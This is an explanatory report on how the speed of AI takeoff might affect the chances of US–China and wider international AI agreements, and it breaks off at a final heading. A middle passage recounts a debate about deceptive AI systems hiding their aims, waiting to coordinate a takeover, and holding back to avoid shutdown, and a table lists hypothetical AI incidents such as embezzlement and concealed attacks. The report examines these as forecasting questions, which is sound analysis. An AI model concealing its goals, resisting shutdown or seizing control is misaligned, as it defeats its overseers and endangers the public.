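# Forecasting international agreement on AI under slow and fast takeoff

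## Takeoff speed, international agreement and conditional probability

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. When asked how likely governments are to agree on limits or safeguards for AI, many people who study advanced AI give one probability for a transition that takes years and another for one that takes weeks. They disagree about which is higher. Some expect a slow transition to leave time for diplomacy, while others doubt that governments will act before something sudden frightens them. The disagreement rests on two factual questions: whether there would be time to negotiate, and whether alarming incidents change what governments do.

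In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An agreement to talk is much weaker than a treaty that restricts what anyone can build, so a forecaster has to specify the level of agreement being forecast, as well as what counts as a fast takeoff.

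### Speed and date

Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. A takeoff could start early but be slow, for example if AI reached human level in 2029 and took until 2038 to get far beyond it. It could also start late but be fast, with AI first reaching human level in the spring of 2065 and the best systems far surpassing every human expert by that autumn. Below, slow takeoff means a transition of several years or more, and fast takeoff means one of months or less. Some writers draw the line elsewhere, in which case this report gives their definitions alongside the term.

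A research note by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a simplified model that predicts when AI will automate coding or AI research, but not how long the step from there to superintelligence will take. Forecasters also revise these two forecasts separately. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of software engineering from late 2029 to mid 2028, but adjusted his assumptions about takeoff only slightly.

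The start date may still be some evidence of takeoff speed. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI compared the four combinations of early or late starts and slow or fast takeoffs, and wrote that many at the company thought an early start with a slow takeoff was the safest. One reason was that an early start leaves less spare computing power for a new method to exploit all at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* grants that a late start with an equally slow takeoff would be even safer. The case for an early start depends on the claim that it makes a slow takeoff more likely, which could be false.

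### Three ways of measuring speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the clock in *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes his three bands: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. A transition of four years, slow in the sense used here, is therefore "moderate" on his scale. Bostrom also gave a simple equation for what sets the pace, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

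Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An AI that works on its own improvement adds to the optimization power, so progress can speed up unless recalcitrance rises as fast.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year output takes about 23 years to double. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out that even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely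 rapid by historical standards. The test is attractive because economists already measure output, but its weakness is that output depends on how widely people use AI as well as on how capable the AI is.

Recent forecasters often measure takeoff from the point where AI takes over AI research, because they expect the feedback to begin there. The AI Futures Project's first milestone, the Automated Coder, arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

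There is no agreed pair of milestones for measuring takeoff. METR measures it from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence and beyond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, measures it from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI and uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 18 months for that interval. Its endpoint is close to Bostrom's starting point. Two people who both say takeoff will last 18 months may therefore be describing successive periods.

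A single figure also doesn't show how the time is divided. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the increase in capability takes about 15 of the 18 months, so a government that waited until that halfway point to open talks would have about three months left.

The 18 months assume full speed, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines as the path a laboratory follows with its usual allocation of computing power and no regulation. Forecasts conditional on takeoff speed should similarly use the speed AI would reach without an agreement, because a treaty that capped training would itself slow takeoff. If "fast" meant the speed that actually occurred, a future with a successful treaty could count as slow takeoff even if AI would have advanced quickly without the treaty. Agreement would then look very unlikely under fast takeoff partly by definition.

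The same takeoff can count as slow by one measure and fast by another. The table follows two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, AI companies keep their best systems for internal use for years. In the second, weaker AI transforms the economy first, and the last step comes suddenly.

| | Quiet laboratories | Booming economy |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Grows 3% a year through 2034, doubles during 2035 | Doubles over 2030–2033, doubles again during 2035 |
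| AI research automated | January 2030 | January 2034 |
| Human-level AI | January 2031 | 1 December 2034 |
| Superintelligence | January 2035 | 9 December 2034 |
| Bostrom's bands | 4 years: moderate | 8 days: fast |
| Christiano's test | Fast | Slow |
| Automated research to superintelligence | 5 years: slow | 11 months: fast |

In the first column, output grows by only about 13 percent in any four years before 2035, so the scenario fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even though progress in the laboratories took half a decade. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes this case, in which AI improves steadily but remains a small part of the economy until just before transforming it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the definitions diverge when rapid gains happen inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. They treat diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy,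 as separate from takeoff. The difference matters a great deal for politics, because any finance ministry would notice an economic boom years ahead but might miss progress confined to laboratories altogether.

People also confuse "slow" with "gradual". In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. People had called such a path slow because it has no sudden jumps, but Davidson thinks the word is a misnomer.

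### Five levels of agreement

"Agreement" also needs a careful definition, since it can mean anything from a hotline between governments to a ban. The levels below are ordered from least to most demanding.

| Level | What each state would have to do |
|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warn the other side promptly of a serious AI incident, and answer when the other side calls |
| Shared testing practice | Tell the other side how it tests advanced models before release or, in a stronger form, run the tests both have settled on |
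| Transparency about training | Declare its large computing sites and what they train, and let outsiders check the declarations |
| Limits on training | Hold training runs to an agreed size or to agreed sites, and stop any developer who goes further |
| Moratorium | Halt the development of more capable AI for a fixed period or until agreed conditions hold |

Governments have come closest to the first level. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical announcements by the White House and the Chinese State Council of a bilateral communication channel for incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Seven weeks later, the two governments had not finished the channel, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*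 (EconoTimes, 2026).

The second level exists as an intention. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month and promised more cooperation on AI, but *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, found no major breakthrough.

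From the third level up, each state has to show the other things it would rather hide, and so needs a way to verify that the other keeps its word. Agreements at these levels exist only as proposals. Gan summarises the most detailed, the AI Futures Project's Plan A of 2026, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Both sides declare their computing power and make their research transparent, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres (the third level). Training takes place only in audited clusters (the fourth), and the pause is a moratorium. Donald Trump rejected all these upper levels in his speech to the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where he opposed anything that might control or restrain the technology, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Trump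 at the APEC summit came out against global regulation of AI*.

Some understandings don't fit on this ladder. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding concerns how states use AI and puts no duty on anyone who builds it.

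A forecaster who gives 90 percent to "an agreement" may have the same expectations as one who gives 5 percent, if the first means an incident channel and the second means a moratorium. A usable forecast specifies the level of agreement, the states that must join and a deadline.

### Conditional probability

The probability of an agreement given a fast takeoff is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. It is usually written P(agreement | fast), with the vertical bar read as "given". It does not imply that the speed causes or prevents the agreement.

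This example uses made-up numbers. It assumes 100 equally likely futures and defines agreement at a single level, such as limits on training.

| | Agreement | No agreement | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Slow takeoff | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| All | 30 | 70 | 100 |

To find P(agreement | fast), ignore every future outside the first row. Of the 40 that remain, 6 contain an agreement, so the answer is 6/40, or 15 percent. In the same way P(agreement | slow) is 24/60, or 40 percent. The overall probability weights each of these by how likely its row is:

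P(agreement) = P(fast) × P(agreement | fast) + P(slow) × P(agreement | slow)

The numbers in the table give 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30, which matches the 30 futures in the bottom row.

P(agreement and fast) is the share of all 100 futures that contain both an agreement and a fast takeoff. Here it is 6 percent, and it equals P(fast) × P(agreement | fast). People easily confuse it with P(agreement | fast), because "a fast takeoff with an agreement" and "an agreement, given a fast takeoff" sound alike, but the two can differ widely. For example, if someone expects a fast takeoff in only 10 of 100 futures, and an agreement in 6 of those 10, their joint probability is also 6 percent, but their conditional probability is 60 percent.

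The formula works only if each future falls into exactly one row. An 18-month transition doesn't clearly fit either "months or less" or "several years or more". A forecaster who thinks such transitions are likely should either add a third row to the table and a third term to the sum, or specify which existing row includes them.

Surveys have asked experts conditional questions about takeoff. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and asked how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, and within 30. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. Respondents could therefore estimate the speed of takeoff without predicting when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Müller and Bostrom interpreted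 the 10 percent estimate as a low probability of fast takeoff, meaning takeoff within two years.

Many forecasts of this sort come from forecasting platforms, websites such as Metaculus where people post probabilities for events. A question is resolved when the platform rules on whether the event happened, using criteria fixed in advance. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about seven in ten of the events they give a 70 percent chance occur. Sarma and colleagues find that there are still too few resolved questions about human-level AI to check the calibration of these forecasts.

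## Why a slower takeoff may make agreement more likely

The most common view is that governments are more likely to agree if takeoff is slow or, in the notation above, that P(agreement | slow) is higher than P(agreement | fast). Those who hold it usually also believe that a slow takeoff is less dangerous overall. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people in general "seem to treat slow takeoff as the safer option". The essay questions whether a slow takeoff is safer in every respect, but considers it more likely to end well overall. In a slow takeoff, it says, "everything is already really weird before there's any real danger" of an existential catastrophe.

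In a slower takeoff, political and military leaders would spend years dealing with very powerful AI before AI could threaten everyone. Those years could help diplomacy in four ways: incidents could alarm governments, negotiators would have more time, rivals would see the same evidence of danger, and a lead of a few months would be worth less. A forecaster can accept any one of these arguments without accepting the others.

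### Warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of irreversible catastrophe, that could change minds about the risk. In a slow takeoff, companies spend years selling AI that can do serious but not irreparable harm, and some of it causes enough damage for legislators to notice. Officials who had dismissed the danger as speculation then change their minds, and some of them seek an agreement with other countries because domestic safety rules do not control dangerous systems abroad. In a fast takeoff, AI passes through that range of capability in weeks, so there may be no incident, or no time to investigate one.

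Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made the first half of this argument in 2022. He wrote that in a fast takeoff, the risk of AI taking control never becomes much more obvious than it already was, while in a slow one, many of the same problems appear earlier, in systems that can't cause a catastrophe. He was giving advice about research, and argued that if companies would face these problems anyway, people worried about extinction should look for the ones companies would neglect. But the point also applies to governments, which find it easier to believe in a problem they have already seen.

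The second half of the argument is less secure. For an incident to lead to agreement, people have to blame something general about advanced AI rather than one careless company, and governments have to respond with diplomacy as well as domestic rules. It's easy to imagine governments still being unable to coordinate after a decade of worsening accidents. The relevant evidence is how governments have responded to past incidents, which is discussed later.

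### Whether gradual progress brings warning shots

Even the first half is disputed. AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah argued about it with Daniel Kokotajlo in an online discussion that began in late 2020.

Hubinger was concerned with deceptive AI, meaning systems that hide aims their developers never intended. He expected the most advanced systems to be very similar, since companies would copy what worked and use each generation of AI to help build the next. If one system was deceptive, the others probably would be too. They could all wait, then act together once people could no longer undo the damage, so by default he expected no warning shot for deception.

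Shah thought this required a sudden jump. AI systems taken together would have to go from barely managing any deception to carrying out a coordinated plan, and he saw no reason to expect that if progress was otherwise gradual. He listed several ways a warning could come first:

- A system too incompetent to count as having good or bad aims does something that makes the danger of stronger versions clear.
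- A system with bad aims tries to deceive people and fails.
- A system that is about to be replaced gambles on a plan it knows will probably fail.
- A person, or another AI, demonstrates convincingly that a system has bad aims.

Kokotajlo replied that Hubinger's argument didn't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He distinguished the abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to know whether a takeover would succeed, all of which could improve smoothly. In an example with invented dates, AI becomes good at deception in 2030 and good at judging its own chances in 2031, but can't seize power until 2033. A system that wanted power would have no reason to try in 2032, so the first attempt would be the one that worked. Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny, where sailors keep quiet until enough of them are ready, even though discontent has grown gradually.

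Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but he didn't think this was very relevant to predicting the future. He had smaller warning shots in mind. People often deceive one another without being able to take over the world, and an AI might similarly trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo answered that the company would shut such a system down, so an AI with longer-term plans would have a reason to hold back. But he conceded that if minor incidents count as warning shots, he was fairly confident that a complete absence of them would mean progress had been discontinuous.

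At Kokotajlo's request, Shah gave probabilities for warning shots of increasing severity. They date from the period of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

| Severity | Example | Shah's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: some damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot hides dust under the rug, knowing its owner would object | 95% |
| Moderate: comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
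| Major: heavy damage and huge news | An AI blows up an enemy building after hiding the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Strong: a failed attempt to take over the world | An AI tries to release a pandemic that would kill everyone, and fails | 20% |

Shah's probabilities are conditional on progress being continuous and on nobody having solved the problem in practice by the time AI capable of each level of damage is doing a significant amount of work. He found his own examples somewhat implausible, and he gave 20 percent mostly because he was reluctant to assign an extreme probability to something so hard to predict.

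By the end, much of the disagreement was about how people would react. Kokotajlo expected the weaker kinds of warning shot to make institutions only moderately more careful, whereas Shah expected them to make institutions much more careful. Shah thought politicians would act once experts agreed and could explain simply what might go wrong, so a failure found in a laboratory might be enough. Hubinger thought studying meltdowns in a laboratory was different from having Chernobyl as an example.

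Kokotajlo seems right that gradual progress doesn't guarantee a failed takeover attempt. Shah has the stronger argument about smaller harms, because companies will use many systems that aren't good at hiding their faults. So someone who expects warning shots to produce an agreement should probably expect it to result mainly from smaller incidents, which governments find easiest to ignore.

### Time to negotiate

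A government has to decide that it wants an agreement, settle on what to offer, negotiate, win legislative approval and then set up inspections. Few of these steps can start until the previous one is well under way, so a country can't speed up the process much by assigning more diplomats. As *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out, governments and international organisations "need time to draft, approve and implement new measures". The START nuclear treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed treaty against building superintelligence.

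*Short timelines* argues that extra time during takeoff is more useful than extra time before it, because regulation often responds to events. If that's right, a year in which very powerful AI is already in use is worth more to diplomats than a year in which it's still a prediction, and takeoff speed matters to agreement separately from timelines.

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) described a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their own successors so quickly that people "would lack time for extensive deliberation" or supervision. Several writers had already called for regulation to slow AI development. Others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. A slower takeoff would give people more time to deliberate, but would not by itself reduce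 this competition.

How much time leaders expect to have also matters, and their expectations may be wrong. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, argued that governments that think about strong AI decades ahead are more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic and build up their own defences, because they can see that talks might work before they lose much ground. On this argument, a president who expects a ten-year takeoff may be more likely to open negotiations than one who expects it to be over within months, even if it actually takes a year. Tomasik also thought that a country would lose little by delaying, partly because most AI research at the time seemed to be public. That reason weakens as companies keep more of their work secret.

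The extra time helps only if governments spend it negotiating rather than racing. A longer takeoff also gives countries that are behind more time to catch up, which increases the number of governments that must sign and may make the leader more anxious about its position. It also matters which part of the takeoff is slow, since extra years do little for diplomacy if they come before anyone is worried.

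### Shared evidence about the risk

Two rivals may fail to agree because only one of them fears an AI disaster. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), who compared a race to build advanced AI with the nuclear arms race, argued that this is hard to overcome because a disaster would threaten everyone, while the benefits of building advanced AI first would go mainly to the winner. They expected the powers with "the most optimistic estimates or cavalier attitudes regarding risk" to take the lead.

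Suppose one government puts the chance of disaster from an unrestricted race at 30 percent, and its rival puts it at 2 percent. Each would accept limits on training if it thought the chance was above 10 percent. Their average estimate is 16 percent, but the second government has no reason to sign, so there is no agreement. If both came to put the chance at 15 percent, both would sign, even though the average would have fallen slightly.

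A slow takeoff could bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together. Companies in both countries would use similar AI for years, and each government could watch its own systems fail. Neither would have to rely on the other's warnings, which it might suspect were a trick to slow it down. Officials and scientists on both sides could compare their findings and start to describe the problem in the same terms. In a fast takeoff, a government might have only its rival's word to go on and a few weeks to judge it. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an outright ban would require "strong evidence of very high near-term risks", and such evidence takes time to collect.

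But more experience with AI may not produce more evidence of danger. Companies have a commercial reason to remove faults that their customers can see, and much less reason to remove the others. A social media company will fix a feed that annoys its users, for example, but may leave one that shows them only what they already believe. If companies train AI in a way that rewards the appearance of good behaviour, some of the remaining faults may be well hidden. Both governments could then watch the technology for years and agree that it was safe.

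Good evidence could also make the two governments less likely to agree, because an incident that shows AI is dangerous may show that it's powerful too. Tomasik quotes a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the risks of an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. The consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first. Shared evidence leads to agreement only if each government fears an accident, including one of its own, more than it fears losing the race.

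### The value of a lead and the cost of restraint

When takeoff is slow, a country that is a few months ahead has AI only slightly better than its rival's, so it gives up little by accepting limits. Its rival gains little by secretly breaking them, and if inspectors discover the breach, there is still time to respond. Both governments can therefore accept an agreement that isn't perfectly enforceable.

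In a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months could be decisive. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that a rival only months behind might be "many technological generations behind". They thought a lead of that size was much more likely to let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than any single generation of technology was. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States even with extensive espionage. If one country got a similar head start in a fast takeoff, the others might never catch up.

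The following numbers are made up, and show how much the speed matters once somebody cheats. Two countries agree to stop improving their AI. One keeps its word. The other carries on in secret at full speed until inspectors find out. If capability doubles every *d* months and the breach lasts *t* months, then

Cheater's capability ÷ honest country's capability = 2^(t/d)

A breach that goes undetected for three months gives the cheater about a 1.2-fold advantage (2^(3/12)) with yearly doubling and an 8-fold advantage (2^3) with monthly doubling.

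| Time before detection | Capability doubles yearly | Doubles every three months | Doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

Slow detection ruins an agreement much sooner in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Suppose the honest country can protect itself as long as the cheater is less than twice as capable. Inspectors then have a year to find the breach if the cheater's capability doubles yearly, but only a month if it doubles monthly. An inspection that takes three months is fast enough in the first case but too slow in the second. If it takes four months instead, the cheater's advantage rises from 1.19 times to 1.26 times under yearly doubling, and from 8 times to 16 times under monthly doubling.

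After the inspectors report, the honest country still has to confirm the breach, decide what to do and restart its own work. If that takes two more months, the cheater's advantage after five months is about 1.3 in the slow case and 32 in the fast one. Shulman and Armstrong saw this as an important difference from nuclear weapons. Governments can punish a violation of a nuclear treaty after the fact, but a country that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand sanctions. They also expected cheating to be harder to find, because AI research needs skilled people and computers, while a bomb requires rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment.

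If each government expects that it couldn't catch the other breaking an agreement in time, they may not sign one. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws a similar contrast with the Cold War, when some arms control agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. It argues that a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly "may offer no comparable basis for restraint".

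The example probably exaggerates the danger in one way. A secret project would have fewer chips than an open one and would have to hide its electricity use, so it would likely progress more slowly. If secrecy cut its pace to a third, in three months it would gain a factor of 2 instead of the 8 that monthly doubling would give. No one knows how much military advantage a factor of 8 would bring, which must depend on what the number measures. The comparison between the columns is more reliable than any single entry.

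A country that limits AI also gives up income. Shulman and Armstrong noted that gradual advances in AI offer enormous economic and humanitarian gains, which makes limits politically difficult. In a slow takeoff, those gains grow for years, and more companies and voters come to depend on them. Limits on training would then harm a country's security less than in a fast takeoff, but might reduce its income more. The fourth argument therefore works only if governments care more about security than income. This seems plausible for the United States and China, but less so for a country that never expected to win the race.

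### Gradual progress can still be too quick

All four arguments depend on how many months or years the transition takes, not just on whether progress is smooth. A thousandfold increase in capability takes about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year and ten months at one a month. Both paths are continuous, but only the first is long enough for a negotiation like START. Tom Davidson's model, described earlier, has no sudden jumps either, but its transition takes only about four years, less than half the time START took.

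This is a serious objection to concluding from continuous progress alone that governments will have time. It applies most strongly to limits on training or a moratorium, because these need inspections. But two governments could set up an incident channel during a four-year transition, and possibly during a much shorter one.

The pace can also change during a takeoff. In Gan's scenario, half of the increase in capability comes in the last three months. Governments might negotiate during the slow period and design inspections to suit it, then find them too slow for the fast period at the end. Lengthening that last period would help governments more than adding the same delay at the beginning.

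## Why a sudden takeoff may help agreement, or speed may matter little

Some people think agreement is more likely under a fast takeoff than a slow one, because governments may respond better to one obvious danger than to a long series of small ones. Others think the probability is about the same in both cases, usually because they expect it to be low either way.

### A danger with a clear threshold

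The 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that predicts a better outcome overall from slow takeoff also gives a reason for doubt. Some dangers begin at a definite moment. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Decades later, people feared that a particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, would destroy the planet. In both cases scientists knew which action might cause the catastrophe, so they could study the risk beforehand. They concluded that there was no real danger and went ahead.

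A fast takeoff might be similar if one identifiable project is about to set it off. In a slow takeoff, each new system is only slightly better than the last, and researchers may never stop to weigh the risk of the next one. Fifty steps that each have a 1 percent chance of disaster have a combined chance of about 40 percent (1 − 0.99^50). Few governments would allow a single experiment with that much risk, but they might allow each of the fifty steps.

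The essay guesses that people would halt such a project if the case for danger was easy to follow and nobody could easily show that disaster was very unlikely. The two examples support this only weakly. Scientists checked for a catastrophe in both, but neither project was halted, so the examples don't show that scientists would give up something valuable to avoid one. The essay doubts whether the projects would have stopped if the findings had been less reassuring. It also notes that people who gave up a technology mostly did so when it was causing visible, continuing harm or when they lost no great advantage by stopping. A slow takeoff seems more likely to produce visible harm.

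The two cases also differ in how well the risk can be estimated and in what governments want. Physicists could estimate the risk of igniting the atmosphere from well-understood physics, whereas no one can calculate what a new AI system will do. Nobody wanted to ignite the atmosphere, but a government in a race may want to be the first to set off a takeoff. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks others can't stop it in time. A clear threshold could encourage such a dash as easily as it encourages restraint.

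### Whether governments know where the threshold is

Economists have tested how thresholds affect cooperation, with climate change in mind. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which each member of a group receives money and can spend some of it on imaginary cuts in emissions. If the group spends too little, it crosses a threshold and everyone suffers heavy losses. Groups that know where the threshold is can usually avoid crossing it. When groups are unsure where it is, cooperation collapses and they almost always cross it, although people still cooperate more than they do with no threshold.

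An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose each of five countries gives up 10 units by holding back and would lose 50 in a disaster. If everyone knows that all five must hold back to prevent the disaster, and four have done so, the fifth will give up 10 to avoid losing 50. Now suppose nobody knows how much restraint is enough, and each country that holds back lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. The fifth country would give up 10 for a benefit to itself of only 2.5 (5 percent of 50), so it refuses, and the other four reason the same way. Yet if all five held back, the chance of disaster would fall by 25 points, which is worth 12.5 to each country, more than the 10 it gave up.

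When the threshold is known, countries face what economists call a coordination game, in which each does best to cooperate if enough others do. When it is uncertain, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to leave the sacrifice to the others. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that people still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew where the threshold was. Cooperation may also survive a little uncertainty about the threshold's location. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would succeed if this uncertainty was below a certain level and fail if it was higher, and their experiments strongly supported the prediction.

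The experiments tested groups playing for money, not governments, and their results only partly support the clear-threshold argument. A sudden takeoff would help most if governments knew roughly what would trigger it, but at present they don't. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. The experiments suggest that a danger with an uncertain threshold is better for cooperation than one with no threshold. If a fast takeoff has an uncertain threshold and a slow takeoff has none, a fast takeoff is better for agreement, but by much less than the collider example suggests.

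Governments could also set a limit themselves. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose banning any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations and monitoring those above 10^22. With a limit like this, everyone would know what counts as a violation, even if nobody knows where the danger starts. Governments would have to keep lowering it, though, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, a run too small to need monitoring could produce an AI as capable as one from the largest run the proposal would allow today.

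### How many governments must agree

Slow progress also gives more countries time to catch up. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that a slow takeoff would probably involve more developers and spread powerful AI more widely than one in which a single laboratory suddenly jumps ahead. Commercial rewards may grow, the cost of entry may fall, and staff may leave existing laboratories to found new ones.

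Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A six-month takeoff might therefore involve only two countries, while a five-year takeoff could involve several more.

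Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement works only if every party joins, and that each party independently has an 80 percent chance of joining. The chance that all *n* parties join is then 0.8^n.

| Parties | Chance that all join | What each party's chance would have to be for an even chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 71% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 93% |

The assumption of independence makes large agreements look harder than they are. Governments follow the same news and watch one another. If each has an 80 percent chance of joining, but a single event would persuade either all of them or none, the chance that all of them join is 80 percent whether there are two or ten. The most powerful countries can also persuade others to join. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition that included the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. If those two each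 have an independent 80 percent chance of joining, and each of the other eight has a 97 percent chance if both do, the chance that all ten join is about 50 percent, compared with 11 percent if all ten decided independently with an 80 percent chance each.

An agreement may not need every country to join. MIRI argues that a coalition could prevent dangerous projects elsewhere if it controlled the supply of advanced chips. American companies design most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. Counting China, an agreement might therefore need five governments. Getting all five to join would still be hard if they decide independently, but the number would not grow each time another country learned to train a good model.

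MIRI worries that countries outside the coalition would recruit researchers from member states or host secret work for them, and that over many years these countries' algorithms might improve enough to make up for a shortage of chips. Companies in those countries might also undercut firms that had to pay for safety and inspections, which would give those firms a reason to lobby against joining.

Part of the argument from the number of countries involved is about timelines rather than takeoff speed. More countries will learn to build advanced AI over time, whether or not takeoff has started, so a fast takeoff that began late could involve ten countries from the first day. OpenAI made the point about timelines in a footnote quoted in *Short timelines*, writing that shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination". An extremely sudden takeoff might involve just one country. That country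 could decide to stop, but this would not be an international agreement, and the country might see no need for one.

### Getting used to gradual change

People may also get used to AI that improves gradually. The Effective Altruism Forum essay finds it more plausible that people will come to dismiss warnings about AI as alarmist than that they will treat it like nuclear power, which everyone knows needs extensive safety measures. By then they may depend on AI too heavily to want to scale it back. The essay compares this reliance to using a calculator, whose results hardly anyone checks by hand. After several years of good advice from an AI, officials might stop checking its advice too.

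Some of this complacency would be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI progress is safe throughout and a 50 percent chance that disaster strikes at one of the next 20 steps, each equally likely. At the start, the chance of disaster at the next step is 2.5 percent. After ten steps without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen has fallen from 50 to 33 percent, but the chance that it happens at the next step has risen to 3.3 percent. This person is right to worry less overall, even though the immediate danger has increased. A government that looks only at the overall trend could lose interest in an agreement just as one becomes more urgent.

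The example assumes that nothing goes wrong. Shah, whose estimates for warning shots appear above, expected gradual progress to bring plenty of smaller incidents, and people who see an AI embezzle money or damage a power grid may not relax. But people also get used to accidents. Most countries tolerate more deaths from driving than they would accept from a new technology. It seems hard to predict whether ten years of minor AI failures would make voters more or less alarmed.

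### A sudden takeoff may go unseen

A sudden danger can bring governments together only if they find out about it. In a fast takeoff, the crucial progress might happen inside one company, as in the "quiet laboratories" scenario, with no unusual products on sale and no change in the economy. The clear-threshold argument applies only when people know which project is dangerous. The essay that makes this argument also acknowledges that a fast takeoff would make it easier for one fairly small project to go ahead alone. In a slow takeoff, outsiders would be more likely to notice where a project was heading and have time to intervene.

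The cause of a sudden takeoff might be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery wouldn't require a new data centre or more electricity, so inspectors counting chips would see nothing unusual. A government might learn of it only from the company, a whistleblower or a spy, and would then have to convince its rival that the threat was real. The emergency deal some forecasters expect would require governments to do all this within weeks.

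The view that a sudden takeoff helps agreement is most convincing if governments know about the danger early enough to act and believe that the transition will be fast once it begins. The clear threshold is of no use to them if they discover a fast takeoff only when it is nearly over.

### Distrust at any speed

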